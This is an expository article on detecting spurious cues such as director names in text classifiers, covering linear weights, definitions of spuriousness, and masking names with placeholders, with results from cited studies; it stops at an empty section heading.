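# Detecting Shortcuts in Text Classifiers by Removing Input Words and Reading Weights

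## What a shortcut in a text classifier is

A text classifier is a program that assigns labels to texts. Mail services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary messages, and websites use them to flag abusive comments. Researchers have long used film reviews to study sentiment classification, the task of sorting texts into favourable and unfavourable. Developers build a classifier from texts that people have already labelled, rather than writing its rules by hand. A training algorithm adjusts the classifier so that its answers match those labels as often as possible. The classifier can come to rely on anything in the text that improves the match, even if it has little to do with the property the label stands for.

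Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a simple classifier to sentences from film reviews and looked at the words that moved its score most. "Enjoyable" and "masterpiece" counted as positive, as they should, but so did "Spielberg". Many of Steven Spielberg's films have had good reviews, so his name occurs mostly in favourable sentences, and the classifier gave the name itself a positive weight. The name of Steven Seagal, an actor best known for martial-arts films, counted as more negative than the word "failure".

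A spurious cue is a feature of the text that predicts the label in a dataset but is not part of what the label means. "Spielberg" is a spurious cue here because a favourable review is one whose writer liked the film, and a writer can dislike a Spielberg film. A shortcut is a spurious cue that a trained model relies on. A model relies on a cue if its output changes when someone changes the cue and keeps the rest of the text as fixed as possible. For example, if replacing "Spielberg" with "Kevin" lowers the score, the model relies on the name.

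Cues can be much harder to spot than a famous surname. In *Quantifying the Task-Specific Information in Text-Based Classifications*, Zhu, Balagopalan and colleagues (2021) treat the number of punctuation marks, very common words such as "the" and "to", and the share of words that two paired sentences have in common as possible shortcuts. They admit that including common words is debatable, since "I" and "you" carry meaning, though "I like this movie" and "You like this movie" are both favourable. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, add style and subject matter to the list. One of their examples is a set of beer reviews in which professional critics write formally and give low ratings, so formal prose alone predicts a low rating.

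### From words to a score

A classifier computes with numbers, so the text must first be converted into numbers, most simply by counting words. For each word t in a fixed vocabulary, x_t is the number of times t occurs in the text. The counts don't depend on word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" give the same counts. A common refinement, TF-IDF (term frequency times inverse document frequency), multiplies each count by a factor that shrinks as more documents contain the word. In one common version the factor is ln(N/n_t), where N is the number of documents and n_t is the number that contain t. In a collection of 10,000 reviews, a word that occurs in 5,000 of them gets a factor of about 0.7, and a name that occurs in ten gets about 6.9.

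A linear classifier turns these numbers into a score by a weighted sum:

f(x) = b + Σ w_t x_t

The sum runs over the vocabulary, w_t is the weight of word t, and b is a constant. Training sets the weights and b. A score above zero means "favourable" and a score below zero means "unfavourable". Logistic regression, the kind of linear classifier that Wang and Culotta used, also uses the function 1/(1 + e^(−f)) to convert the score to a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as a probability.

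Suppose a classifier uses word counts as features and scores the review "dull Spielberg film" with these invented weights: −0.9 for "dull", 1.3 for "Spielberg", 0 for "film", and b = 0.1. The score is 0.1 − 0.9 + 1.3 + 0 = 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62, so the classifier labels the review favourable. Replacing "Spielberg" with a name whose weight is zero lowers the score to −0.8, a probability of 0.31, and changes the label to unfavourable, although the writer found the film dull in both cases.

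BERT, a language model that developers adapt to a task by further training, is one example of a neural classifier. Such a classifier turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers, where each token's numbers come to depend on the tokens around it. It therefore has no single weight for "Spielberg", and the name can raise the output in one sentence and barely change it in another.

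### A cue in the data and a cue in the model

People easily confuse whether the name predicts the label in the data with whether the trained model uses it, but the two questions need different evidence. Counting labels in the dataset is enough to show, without a model, that "Spielberg" is associated with praise. Finding out whether a model uses the name requires changing the input and checking how the output responds.

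Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) show in *UNMASK* that a word can predict a label in a dataset without a model trained on that dataset relying on it. They used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the classifier must decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high for examples with the word "never" as for examples without it. As they point out, this figure does not show whether BERT, once trained on MNLI, relies on the word. So they had a language model edit cues out of the examples while keeping the relation between the two sentences, and measured how much the prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of ten cues that had a firm statistical tie to a label. For RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, they confirmed six, and it did not rely in the same way on the cues for contradiction that BERT used.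 Both models were trained on MNLI, so the dataset cannot explain this difference.

On sentiment data, the same procedure found no cue that the model relied on. The procedure tests only cues that a language model has proposed beforehand, so the model may still rely on others. The result does show that a list of correlations in a dataset can be a poor guide to how a classifier trained on it behaves.

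Relying on a word is not in itself a fault, since a sentiment classifier should react to "dull". *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes two kinds of test. An invariance test changes something that the analyst believes does not causally affect the label, such as the director's name, and the prediction should stay the same. A sensitivity test makes roughly the smallest change that flips the true label, and the prediction should flip too.

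### Why a random test split hides the problem

Developers usually measure a classifier's accuracy on a random part of the labelled data that they held out of training. This exposes a classifier that has merely memorised its examples, but not one that relies on shortcuts, because a random split puts the same cues into the training and test data in about the same proportions. If nine in ten training reviews that name Spielberg are favourable, about nine in ten test reviews that name him will be too, and a classifier that treats the name as praise will score well on them.

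Zhou and colleagues measured how much a test of this kind can miss by planting a cue in Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars. They deleted the word "honestly" throughout, then added it to none of the one-star reviews, to 25%, 50% and 75% of those with two, three and four stars, and to every five-star review. BERT, trained on these reviews, gave the right rating for 63.4% of a test set with the same rates, but only 36.4% of a test set with the rates reversed, so that "honestly" marked the one-star reviews. When they repeated the experiment with short texts labelled for one of four emotions, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 20.3%, which is worse than random guessing. A developer who saw only the 91.4% would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Natural cues are seldom as strong as this one, so these results don't show how far accuracy would fall on ordinary data, but the ordinary test would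 also fail to reveal a weaker cue.

The reversed test set is an artificial case of distribution shift, a difference between training and test data, for example in source or topic. Shifts also occur naturally. In Wang and Culotta's example, if Spielberg makes a bad film, the classifier labels complaints about it as praise.

Scoring subgroups of a single test set separately can also reveal a shortcut. Suppose 100 test reviews name Spielberg, 90 of them favourable and 10 unfavourable. A classifier that calls all 100 favourable is right on 90% of them but wrong on all 10 unfavourable ones. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the subgroup where it does worst, is zero. This measure matters most when the subgroups correspond to groups of people. In collections of online comments, terms for ethnic groups often occur with the label "toxic" because members of those groups are often harassed.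 A classifier that relies on these terms will flag harmless comments that contain them. For CivilComments, a dataset of this kind, Ravuru and Srivastava combine two labels with eight demographic identities to form 16 groups and report accuracy on the worst one.

Removing a shortcut can lower a classifier's overall score. Wang and Culotta gradually removed suspect words from their classifier's vocabulary and measured its performance separately on sentences where those words mislead it, such as an unfavourable sentence containing "Spielberg", and on sentences where they help. Performance on the misleading sentences rose by up to 20% for film reviews and up to 30% for reviews of Kindle books. It fell by about 20% on the other sentences, which were more numerous, so overall performance went down.

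To score a classifier by group, though, someone must already suspect a particular shortcut. For example, they must think of Spielberg before they can set up the group "unfavourable reviews that name Spielberg".

### What counts as spurious

Few people would accept the word "Spielberg" as evidence that a review is positive. Researchers disagree about whether relying on words like "amazing" and "not" is a shortcut, and this disagreement affects what an audit of a classifier should look for.

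Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in any task that requires understanding language, every single word that predicts the label on its own is an artefact of the dataset, including "amazing". They define a competency problem as a task in which p(y | x_i), the probability of a label given one feature, is uniform over the labels for every feature. With two labels, each probability is 0.5. They reason that a competent reader does not judge a review by "amazing" alone, because the word can be sarcastic or negated. It appears mostly in praise because of reviewers' habits, and a program that exploits those habits has learned little about how words combine into meaning. Gardner and colleagues accept that exploiting them is useful to someone who only wants accurate labels for film reviews, but they object to treating the resulting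 accuracy as evidence that a machine understands how people express sentiment.

They back this with an argument about how people make datasets. Suppose annotators draw examples from a balanced source, but whenever a certain word appears with label 0, they discard the example with probability r and draw again. Among the remaining examples with that word, the share with label 1 is 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the share is two thirds, and collecting more data from the same annotators only makes the estimate of that share more precise. So mild habits create lasting correlations between words and labels. Gardner and colleagues detect these with a z-statistic, where earlier work had ranked words by pointwise mutual information. Models learn the correlations too. When given single words with no context, a neural classifier trained on SNLI, another collection of sentence pairs, gave "contradiction" an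 average probability 12.5 points higher for the words most closely tied to that label than for the words least tied to it. Gardner and colleagues concede that one-word inputs are unnatural, and a model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that such correlations should not all be treated alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict praise, if reviewers happen to like pizza. Changing "pizza" to "movie" usually leaves the label the same, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" flips it. When no change to a word alters the label, the label is counterfactually invariant to that word. Eisenstein builds a toy grammar to show how a word can be informative even when the label is invariant to it. Half of the grammar's reviews are about pizza and half about sushi, and a number α sets how closely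 the food correlates with the verdict, so that a pizza review is favourable with probability (1 + α)/2. At α = 0.6, 80% of pizza reviews are favourable, although the food's name has no influence on any label. The strongest reason for treating the two words differently is that α might be negative in another town, whereas a town where "amazing" means bad is much harder to imagine.

Conversely, a word can matter even if it does not predict the label on its own. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four texts, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets the strict criterion, yet exchanging "good" for "bad" always flips the label. A model can also learn this set by memorising the pairs, and will then get "not very good" wrong.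 Balancing the pairs as well would only move the problem to triples, and a dataset balanced for every combination of words has nothing left to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt the goal, since knowing what a word usually means is part of knowing a language, and a reader with little context needs such defaults. These are strong objections to using the strict view as a guide for building training data, but weaker objections to the narrower claim that a high score on unbalanced data is weak evidence of understanding.

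That leaves "not". Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, measure a word's role by two probabilities. Write Y(X = x) for the label a text would have if the word in some position were x. Averaged over contexts,

probability of necessity = p( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y )

probability of sufficiency = p( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y )

A word's necessity for a label is the chance that the label would change if another word that fits the context replaced it. Its sufficiency is the chance that putting it into a text with a different label would give that text the label. The film title "Titanic" in a review scores about zero on both, while "not" has high necessity and low sufficiency. For example, given that a price differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, "The differential will not grow" is a contradiction, but a reader can't tell what the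 label is if "not" is replaced with a blank. Joshi and colleagues call both kinds of word spurious because neither is enough to decide the label, but they want a model to ignore "Titanic" and to use "not" together with the rest of the sentence.

Their experiments suggest that the distinction matters in practice. They trained RoBERTa on sentence pairs in which neither a meaningless "!!" nor the overlap of words between the sentences predicted the label, and then erased each feature in turn from the numbers the model computes internally. Erasing "!!" had little effect on the model's performance. Erasing word overlap greatly reduced accuracy on pairs where overlap points to the wrong label, because the model needed information about the overlap to classify those pairs correctly.

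The two kinds also require different tests. Swapping one name for another shows whether a model ignores names, but a model that changes its answer when "not" is removed is behaving correctly. Testing whether it relies on "not" or on word overlap alone requires keeping that feature and varying the rest of the text, which introduces other difficulties. On non-entailed pairs with high word overlap, Joshi and colleagues found that RoBERTa was right 93.6% of the time when the pairs came from MNLI itself and 56.2% when they came from HANS, a test set written to catch this shortcut. HANS also contains passives and words such as "probably" in constructions that are rare in MNLI, so some of the gap may have other causes. The scheme is also hard to apply, because people have to relabel altered texts to estimate the two probabilities. On a strict reading, hardly any word is sufficient in every context,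 so nearly every feature would again count as spurious.

If a spurious cue is a feature that plays no part in the label's meaning, then directors' names and a stray "!!" are spurious cues, but the word "not" isn't. A model that answers "contradiction" whenever the input contains "not" is still wrong, but its mistake is ignoring the other words, and removing "not" from the input would make the problem worse.

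Published research usually defines spurious correlations more loosely than any of these positions. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found that only 4% used a causal definition. More often, papers called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise to new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), could do social harm (28%) or is not one a human would use (18%), and some gave several of these reasons. The most common reason is incomplete because no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset and, as Bell and Wang observe, authors rarely specify which datasets they mean. Eisenstein also concludes that no definition works without knowledge of the task, so somebody has to decide what the label means before any count or experiment can show that a cue is spurious.

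Most words are easy to classify as spurious or genuine. When two annotators sorted strongly weighted words for Wang and Culotta, their raw agreement was as high as 96%, and they disagreed mainly over slang and abbreviations. But the words labeled spurious included "animated", even though a reviewer who calls a performance animated is usually praising it.

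## Masking proper nouns and other word classes

Masking replaces every token in a class, such as all proper nouns, with a placeholder, and the analyst then measures how the predictions change. A rule or a tagger picks out the tokens in the class. Because masking proper nouns removes every name at once, the analyst doesn't need to suspect a particular name first, as scoring by group requires. The method works on any classifier, even one that the analyst can only query. Its results are easy to misread, though, because accuracy can fall either from the loss of the names or because the masked text differs from the model's training data.

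### The procedure

The analyst first chooses which class of words to mask. This is usually names, because they are seldom part of a label's meaning and they change from one year or topic to the next. The analyst can also mask verbs, adjectives, numbers or dates. Some researchers remove whole grammatical classes from benchmark texts to see how much accuracy the classifier keeps.

Next, a program finds the tokens. A part-of-speech tagger gives every token a grammatical class, such as verb or proper noun. An entity recogniser marks text that names a person, place or organisation, and many also mark dates and quantities. The two tools can classify the same word differently. For example, English taggers usually label "Monday" as a proper noun, while an entity recogniser labels it as a date. An analyst who reports masking "names" should therefore say which tool and which of its categories they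 used.

The analyst then replaces the tokens in one of four ways:

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Spielberg sends Hanks to Normandy, and Spielberg brings him home. |
| Deleted | sends to, and brings him home. |
| One placeholder | NAME sends NAME to NAME, and NAME brings him home. |
| Type | PERSON sends PERSON to PLACE, and PERSON brings him home. |
| Numbered | PERSON1 sends PERSON2 to PLACE1, and PERSON1 brings him home. |

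Deleting names hides even how many there were, but it breaks the grammar. Replacing every name with the same placeholder keeps the names' positions. Typed placeholders also distinguish people from places, and numbered ones also show when the same person appears twice. Comparing results from two successive forms of masking therefore shows how much the added information helps the classifier. Small choices in masking can still reveal information. In *Learning from Context or Names?*, Peng, Gao and colleagues (2020) used one placeholder for a name of any length, because one placeholder per word would have revealed the name's length.

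The analyst must also decide whether to retrain. Let x be a text and m(x) its masked version. Let f be a classifier trained on the original texts, and g a new classifier of the same kind trained on masked texts. Then

test-time loss = accuracy of f on x − accuracy of f on m(x)

retraining loss = accuracy of f on x − accuracy of g on m(x)

The test-time loss is evidence about whether f uses the names. The retraining loss shows whether a classifier of this kind needs the names to reach its score. The two can differ widely, because g can learn to use evidence that f did not use.

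Two controls make the results easier to interpret. In the first, the analyst masks the same number of tokens in each text, chosen at random from outside the class, and repeats this with several random draws. This measures how much performance drops from losing tokens in general. In the second, the analyst trains a new classifier on the names alone to measure how well they predict the label in the dataset.

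### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A developer tests a sentiment classifier on 1,000 film reviews, half of them favourable.

| Training text | Test text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 90% |
| Original | Names masked | 78% |
| Original | As many random tokens masked | 88% |
| Names masked | Names masked | 87% |
| Names only | Names only | 74% |

The fall from 90% to 78% means that masking the names changed the label of at least 120 reviews. That alone doesn't show that the model relies on names, because the placeholders themselves may have caused errors. But masking random tokens lowers accuracy by only two points, so about ten of the twelve points seem to come from the names. This figure is an estimate, because random tokens include many words like "the" that a classifier hardly needs. Masking an equal number of common nouns would be a stricter control.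 The developer can tentatively conclude that this model uses names as a shortcut.

The new classifier's 87% accuracy shows that a classifier of this kind can do nearly as well without names. The original model still relied on names, since it lost twelve points when they were removed. The new classifier had to make more use of other words, such as "dull". The three-point difference between the two classifiers is also close to the smallest this test set can detect. With 1,000 reviews, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, and the difference between two independent accuracies has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Because both classifiers label the same reviews, the developer can use McNemar's test, which compares them only on reviews that exactly one of them gets right. Training each classifier several times from different random starts would show how much of the difference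 is due to chance in training.

The 74% is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so names predict the label in this dataset, whether or not the original model used them. The 74% and the 87% can't be converted into shares of the total because many reviews contain both a revealing name and a revealing adjective.

The retrained classifier scores three points lower on this test set, but its predictions no longer depend directly on who made the film.

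Overall accuracy can hide much of the effect of masking, because new errors offset corrected ones. Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2019), in *Towards Ethical Content-Based Detection of Online Influence Campaigns*, trained BERT to separate sentences by suspected Russian influence accounts on Reddit from sentences by randomly chosen users. Training on text with names masked lowered accuracy only from 74.1% to 72.7%. They also tested both versions on English comments by ordinary users who said they were from Russia. The unmasked model wrongly flagged 63.8% of these sentences, and the masked model 43.7%. For users from English-speaking countries, the rate fell only from 38.8% to 36.1%. Masking therefore narrowed the gap between the two groups but did not close it.

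### What the choice of placeholder shows

*On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification* (Suntwal, Paul and colleagues, 2019) applied masking, already an established technique, to checking claims. Delexicalisation means replacing words with markers of their class. The classifier receives a claim and some evidence, and must decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. In early experiments, the researchers had noticed that 31 of the 34 statements containing "American Author" had the same label, a pattern unlikely to hold for claims about science.

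They trained a neural classifier on FEVER, a set of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia, and tested it on FEVER and on data from the Fake News Challenge (FNC), a competition on checking news claims. They also trained on FNC and tested on FEVER. The columns below give accuracy for each pairing of training and test data. For the last row, they also replaced other nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with broad categories such as "motion" or "act".

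| Form of the names | FEVER, tested on FEVER | FEVER, tested on FNC | FNC, tested on FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 83.4% | 48.9% | about 41% |
| Deleted | 75.3% | 40.2% | 33.3% |
| Type | 76.2% | 46.3% | 35.7% |
| Numbered type | 82.3% | 53.6% | 46.5% |
| Numbered, other words also masked | 75.3% | 46.7% | 51.8% |

On FEVER, numbering the placeholders raised accuracy by six points over placeholders that gave only the type, because the numbers marked when the claim and the evidence mentioned the same thing. Restoring the names added only about one more point. An analyst who had only deleted the names would have estimated their value at eight points, although most of that came from information about which names matched.

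Only the numbered types improved accuracy on the other dataset in both directions, although Suntwal and colleagues write that all their masking methods improved it. Plain types and deletion both did worse than the original text in both directions. The improvement from numbering doesn't show that the classifier was free of shortcuts, because numbering preserves the overlap between claim and evidence. Overlap can also mislead a classifier, as results on the HANS test set showed for sentence pairs.

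Peng and colleagues replaced names with different placeholders to find out what names contribute to relation extraction, the task of identifying how two named things are related, such as that Elon Musk founded SpaceX. They used the TACRED dataset, which has 106,264 examples and 42 relation labels, and measured performance with F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. The table shows F1 for BERT and for a convolutional network, an older and weaker kind of model. "Context only" means the placeholders showed only which name was the subject and which was the object.

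| Input | BERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 0.683 | 0.547 |
| Names replaced by types | 0.686 | 0.591 |
| Context only | 0.570 | 0.441 |
| Names only | 0.466 | 0.434 |
| Types only | 0.277 | 0.295 |

Removing all information about the names lowered BERT's score by 0.113, and adding back their types, person and company, reversed the whole drop. BERT therefore needed the types but not the specific names. The convolutional network scored higher with types than with the names themselves, and Peng and colleagues suspect that this weaker model overfits the names.

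Names alone gave BERT a much higher score than types alone, so particular names must predict particular relations. Some of this may come from patterns in the dataset and some from facts about the world that BERT learned in pretraining. *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness*, a 2020 review of the field, reports that in the same kind of comparison, names alone sometimes gave better results than text with the names masked.

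Individual errors can reveal such a bias. In one test sentence, a woman was born in Washington state, but the model trained on full sentences predicted that she lived there. In the training data, "Washington" had occurred only with the label for state of residence. The model trained on types did not make this mistake.

### Names that stop working

If names are a shortcut, masking them should lower accuracy on data similar to the training data and raise it on data where the names no longer go with the same labels. *What constitutes “style” in authorship attribution?* (Sundararajan and Woodard, 2018) found this pattern in authorship attribution, where a program decides which of several known people wrote a text. Sundararajan and Woodard built a language model for each author that predicts every character from the ones before it, and assigned an unknown text to the author whose model predicted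 it best. They repeated the experiment for different word classes, each time replacing all words of one class with the same placeholder.

Their first dataset contained posts by 674 users of the film site IMDb, and their second contained articles by 13 writers for the *Guardian*. With the second dataset, they either tested the models on topics missing from the training texts or trained them on opinion pieces and tested them on book reviews.

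| Masked class | IMDb | *Guardian*, new topic | *Guardian*, new genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| Proper nouns | 58.4% | 80.3% | 82.6% |
| Common nouns | 50.5% | 69.1% | 71.4% |
| Verbs | 63.0% | 67.3% | 74.6% |
| Adjectives | 63.3% | 69.5% | 69.8% |
| Adverbs | 63.9% | 67.9% | 73.0% |

Proper nouns helped the program identify people who keep writing about the same films and actors, but caused errors when a writer changed subject. The gain of ten points or more on the *Guardian* texts is better evidence of a spurious cue than the loss on IMDb, because that loss would also have occurred if names were a legitimate part of style. The *Guardian* collection is small, with at most ten texts per writer for each topic or genre, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

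Masking common nouns on IMDb lowered the score by more than twice as many points as masking proper nouns. The larger drop may come from the amount of text removed, since English prose usually contains many more common nouns, and no run masked random tokens for comparison. On new topics, some common nouns helped and others hurt, as masking only those tied to a particular subject gave 73.1%, better than masking all of them or none. For proper nouns, masking the whole class was better than masking only those tied to a subject.

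Names can also become less useful for classification as time passes. Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021), in *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset*, studied four collections of true and false news from different years. In headlines from 2007 to 2015, 69% of the occurrences of "Barack Obama" were in items labelled fake. In posts about COVID-19 from 2020, the share for "Donald Trump" was 98%. A classifier trained on the older headlines has learned to associate fake news with the name of a president who is no longer in office. The researchers therefore tried replacing each person's name with an office or occupation from Wikidata, a public database, so that both names became "President of the United States".

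When Murayama and colleagues trained BERT on the older headlines and tested it on the COVID-19 posts, this replacement raised accuracy from 53.0% to 68.9%, and deleting all names raised it to 66.4%. But the two collections differ in subject and source as well as date. In a cleaner comparison, they trained on headlines from 2012 to 2015 and tested on headlines from 2016 to 2018 in the same collection. The replacement then raised accuracy only from 63.9% to 66.4%, so the passage of time probably explains a small part of the larger gain. On celebrity news, the replacement lowered the accuracy of the classifier trained on the older headlines from 66% to 59%. Murayama and colleagues attribute this drop to the small overlap in offices and occupations between the political and entertainment collections, but the celebrity test set held only about 100 articles.

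### When masking hardly changes the score

Two studies from 2026 found that masking names made little difference. Both retrained their classifiers, so their results don't show directly whether the unmasked classifiers relied on names.

*KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Sage and Greco, 2026) describes an entry in a competition in which programs classify US presidents' interview answers as clear replies, ambivalent replies or clear non-replies. The dataset's creators had noticed that classifiers did better on items without named entities, and had suggested that names require background knowledge that the text doesn't supply. Sage and Greco tested this by masking people's names and training the smaller version of RoBERTa on the masked text.

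One of their variants used a single placeholder, and the other used numbered placeholders. In their example, the question is whether John Smith supported a proposal, and the answer is that John said Mary Johnson was responsible. A single placeholder makes John and Mary indistinguishable, while numbered placeholders give John the same marker in the question and the answer and give Mary a different one. The program linked "John" to "John Smith" by matching names with similar spelling.

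They reported macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels, over three training runs. It was 0.585 without masking (standard deviation 0.013), 0.570 with the single placeholder (0.006) and 0.566 with numbered placeholders (0.016). These differences are about as large as the variation between runs. The test set is also small, and only 23 of its 308 items are clear non-replies, yet those 23 determine a third of macro-F1. The results therefore show neither a benefit from masking nor a reliable loss. Numbering brought no visible advantage, unlike in fact verification, where matching names between claim and evidence is much of the task. Sage and Greco warn that they masked only people's names, depended on an imperfect recogniser and didn't test on interviews from other sources or speakers, where masking might help more.

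The other study concerns Romansh, a group of related language varieties spoken by about 40,000 people in Switzerland. Model, Ahmadi and Vamvas (2026), in *Robust Language Identification for Romansh Varieties*, built a linear classifier that identifies which of six varieties a text is written in, five regional and one standardised. Such a classifier could use place names as a shortcut, since each regional variety belongs to a particular area. They trained one version on ordinary text and another on text in which a single placeholder replaced the names, each on 487,172 samples.

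| Test texts | Trained on original text | Trained on masked text |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| Broadcast transcripts | 98.8% | 98.1% |
| Textbooks | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| Journalists' notes, absent from training | 90.5% | 90.7% |

Model and colleagues conclude that names carry no information about the variety and that the classifier relies on genuine features of the language. They give a good reason to expect this, which is that the regional media report the same events in several varieties, so the same names appear in all of them. But the accuracies support only the narrower claim that a classifier of this kind doesn't need names to reach its score. Spelling alone distinguishes the varieties so well that names could be informative and still not improve accuracy. Training a classifier on names alone would test whether they carry information about the variety. Masking names in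 the input of the classifier trained on unmasked text would test whether it relies on genuine features of the language rather than on names.

Two details of the design also limit the comparison. The researchers left the dictionary entries in the training data unmasked, because these contained very few names and masking them would have taken a lot of resources. They also describe masking only for the training data. If the test texts kept their names, the second column shows how well a classifier trained without names performs on ordinary text, which is useful but is not the retraining loss defined above.

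### Tagger errors and names with meaning

Every result so far depends on a program that finds the names, and such programs make mistakes. The one that Crothers and colleagues used classed "Trump" and "Bitcoin" as organisations and the smiling emoticon ":D" as a person. In an example from Suntwal and colleagues, the program found "Airbus A380" in the claim but missed "A380" in the evidence, so the numbering didn't link the two mentions. A missed name stays in the text as a cue, so the test understates how much the model relies on names. If the program also masks ordinary words, the test counts the loss of other evidence as reliance on names.

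An analyst can measure these errors by checking a few hundred texts by hand and counting both kinds of mistake. Reading through the strings that the program masked most often also helps, since a wrongly masked emoticon would stand out there. The analyst should count errors separately for each label, because if the tagger misses more names in carelessly typed posts, and most of those posts are fake, the surviving names become a new cue. A strict threshold avoids false alarms but probably lets more names through. Model and colleagues, for example, masked a name only if their recogniser gave it a score of at least 0.98.

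A more basic objection is that some names are legitimate evidence. Peng and colleagues examined a sample of the errors that BERT made only when it couldn't see the names. In 42% of them, the sentence still stated the relation clearly, and the model missed it. In another 31%, even a person could not have identified the relation without the names. One such sentence mentions the leader of a Baptist group, and the correct answer is her religion, so masking "Baptist" removes the answer. In the remaining 27%, masking made the sentence ambiguous, for example between a country and a state.

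Types restore only some of this information. One of the relations in TACRED is that two names refer to the same person. The similarity between "Ruben" and "Ruben van Assouw" is good evidence for that relation, and replacing both names with PERSON removes this evidence.

Whether a name is legitimate evidence also depends on the task. Anschütz, Mosca and Groh (2024), in *Simpler becomes Harder*, ran ready-made classifiers on news sentences and simplified versions of them, and counted how often the label changed. When they replaced all names in both versions with the same placeholder, the label changed less often for classifiers of fake news and emotion, but more often for a topic classifier. They suggest that removing the names made the sentences more ambiguous, which is plausible, since a team's name is good evidence that an article is about sport.

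### Clues that remain after masking

Masking a name does not always remove the information it carried. One post in Murayama and colleagues' data claims that 18 countries asked "PM Modi" to lead a task force against the coronavirus. Their masking replaced "Modi" with a placeholder but left "PM", and a classifier that has seen many such posts could treat "PM" next to a placeholder much as it treated the name. Similarly, in a film review, "the director of the shark film" would still identify Spielberg if his name were masked.

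A replacement can also be too specific. For Modi, Wikidata supplied "Chief Minister of Gujarat", an office he had left in 2014. Few people have held it, so in news about India's government this label identifies him almost as well as his name does.

Such clues matter most after retraining. In the invented example, the classifier trained on masked reviews reached 87%, but part of that score could still come from clues to who directed the film. The analyst can check by training a second classifier to predict the masked name from the rest of the text. If it is right far more often than it would be by always predicting the most common name, the remaining text still contains information about the name. The analyst can then mask titles and offices too, but this removes more of the text.

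A classifier can use the placeholders themselves as a cue. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out the same problem with retraining on images, where the new model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. In a news collection where false stories name more people than true ones, a classifier could do well by counting placeholders. To find out how much this contributes, an analyst can train a classifier on only the number and positions of the placeholders.

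### Masked text as unfamiliar input

The most serious objection to masking at test time is that the model was never trained on text full of placeholders. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be in an image classifier. Its accuracy fell from 76.68% on ordinary photographs to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with a constant colour. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the needed information, but the original network could not use it because the images looked unlike anything in its training data.

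Hooker and colleagues conclude that retraining is necessary to separate the effect of lost information from the effect of strange input. Masking names usually changes much less than 90% of a text, so the distortion should be smaller, but its size in any particular case is unknown without a control. Hooker and colleagues also acknowledge that when two features carry the same information, accuracy after retraining may not fall until both are removed. They demonstrate this on artificial data and recommend removing features in increasing amounts to look for a sudden drop. For text, an analyst might mask people's names first, then film titles, then every proper noun.

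In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject this argument for retraining. They argue that if an analyst replaces some words and a trained model becomes less confident, the replacement must be the cause, because nothing else has changed. A model trained on masked text is a different model, so its behaviour cannot establish what the original model does.

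They see a different problem. Suppose a developer trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then tests it by masking the only word in the input. Every masked input is now the same lone placeholder, which never appeared in training. The model still gives it some probability of being favourable, but the training data did nothing to determine that probability, which may depend on the random numbers used to start training. If the model gives "masterpiece" a probability of 0.9, the word will seem to contribute 0.6 when the placeholder gets 0.3, but only 0.3 when the placeholder gets 0.6. Part of this result doesn't reflect what the model learned from data, though readers expect it to.

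The two positions are compatible because they answer different questions. Hase and colleagues are right that a test-time loss describes the model's behaviour, and it is enough for someone who only wants to know how the model handles masked text. But a test of whether the model relies on names should change only the name, and an unfamiliar placeholder also makes the text look less normal. The random-token control addresses this problem because it inserts the same placeholder equally often.

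Hase and colleagues' own remedy is to train the model on masked text as well as ordinary text. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label in which only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens remain, chosen at random. The resulting model handles both kinds of input, so the analyst can mask words at test time and study the same model that makes the predictions. Across six datasets, this training lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 0.7 points on average. It does not help with a classifier that is already in use, because it produces a new one. It may also change what the model relies on, since the model has to learn to label many copies from which the names are missing.

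Replacing names with other names avoids placeholders. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) includes three altered versions of each New Testament verse: one with different names, one with the names masked and one with only the names. The task is to match a written verse to spoken translations, and most translations keep the sound of the names, so a system could find the right recording from the names alone. A verse with swapped names still reads like ordinary text, so a change in the result is harder to attribute to strange input. But the new names can have their own associations. If "Seagal" replaces "Spielberg" in a film review, the score may fall because the model has learned to associate the new name with negative reviews, so an analyst needs to try several replacements for each name.

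## Accuracy that survives when needed information is removed

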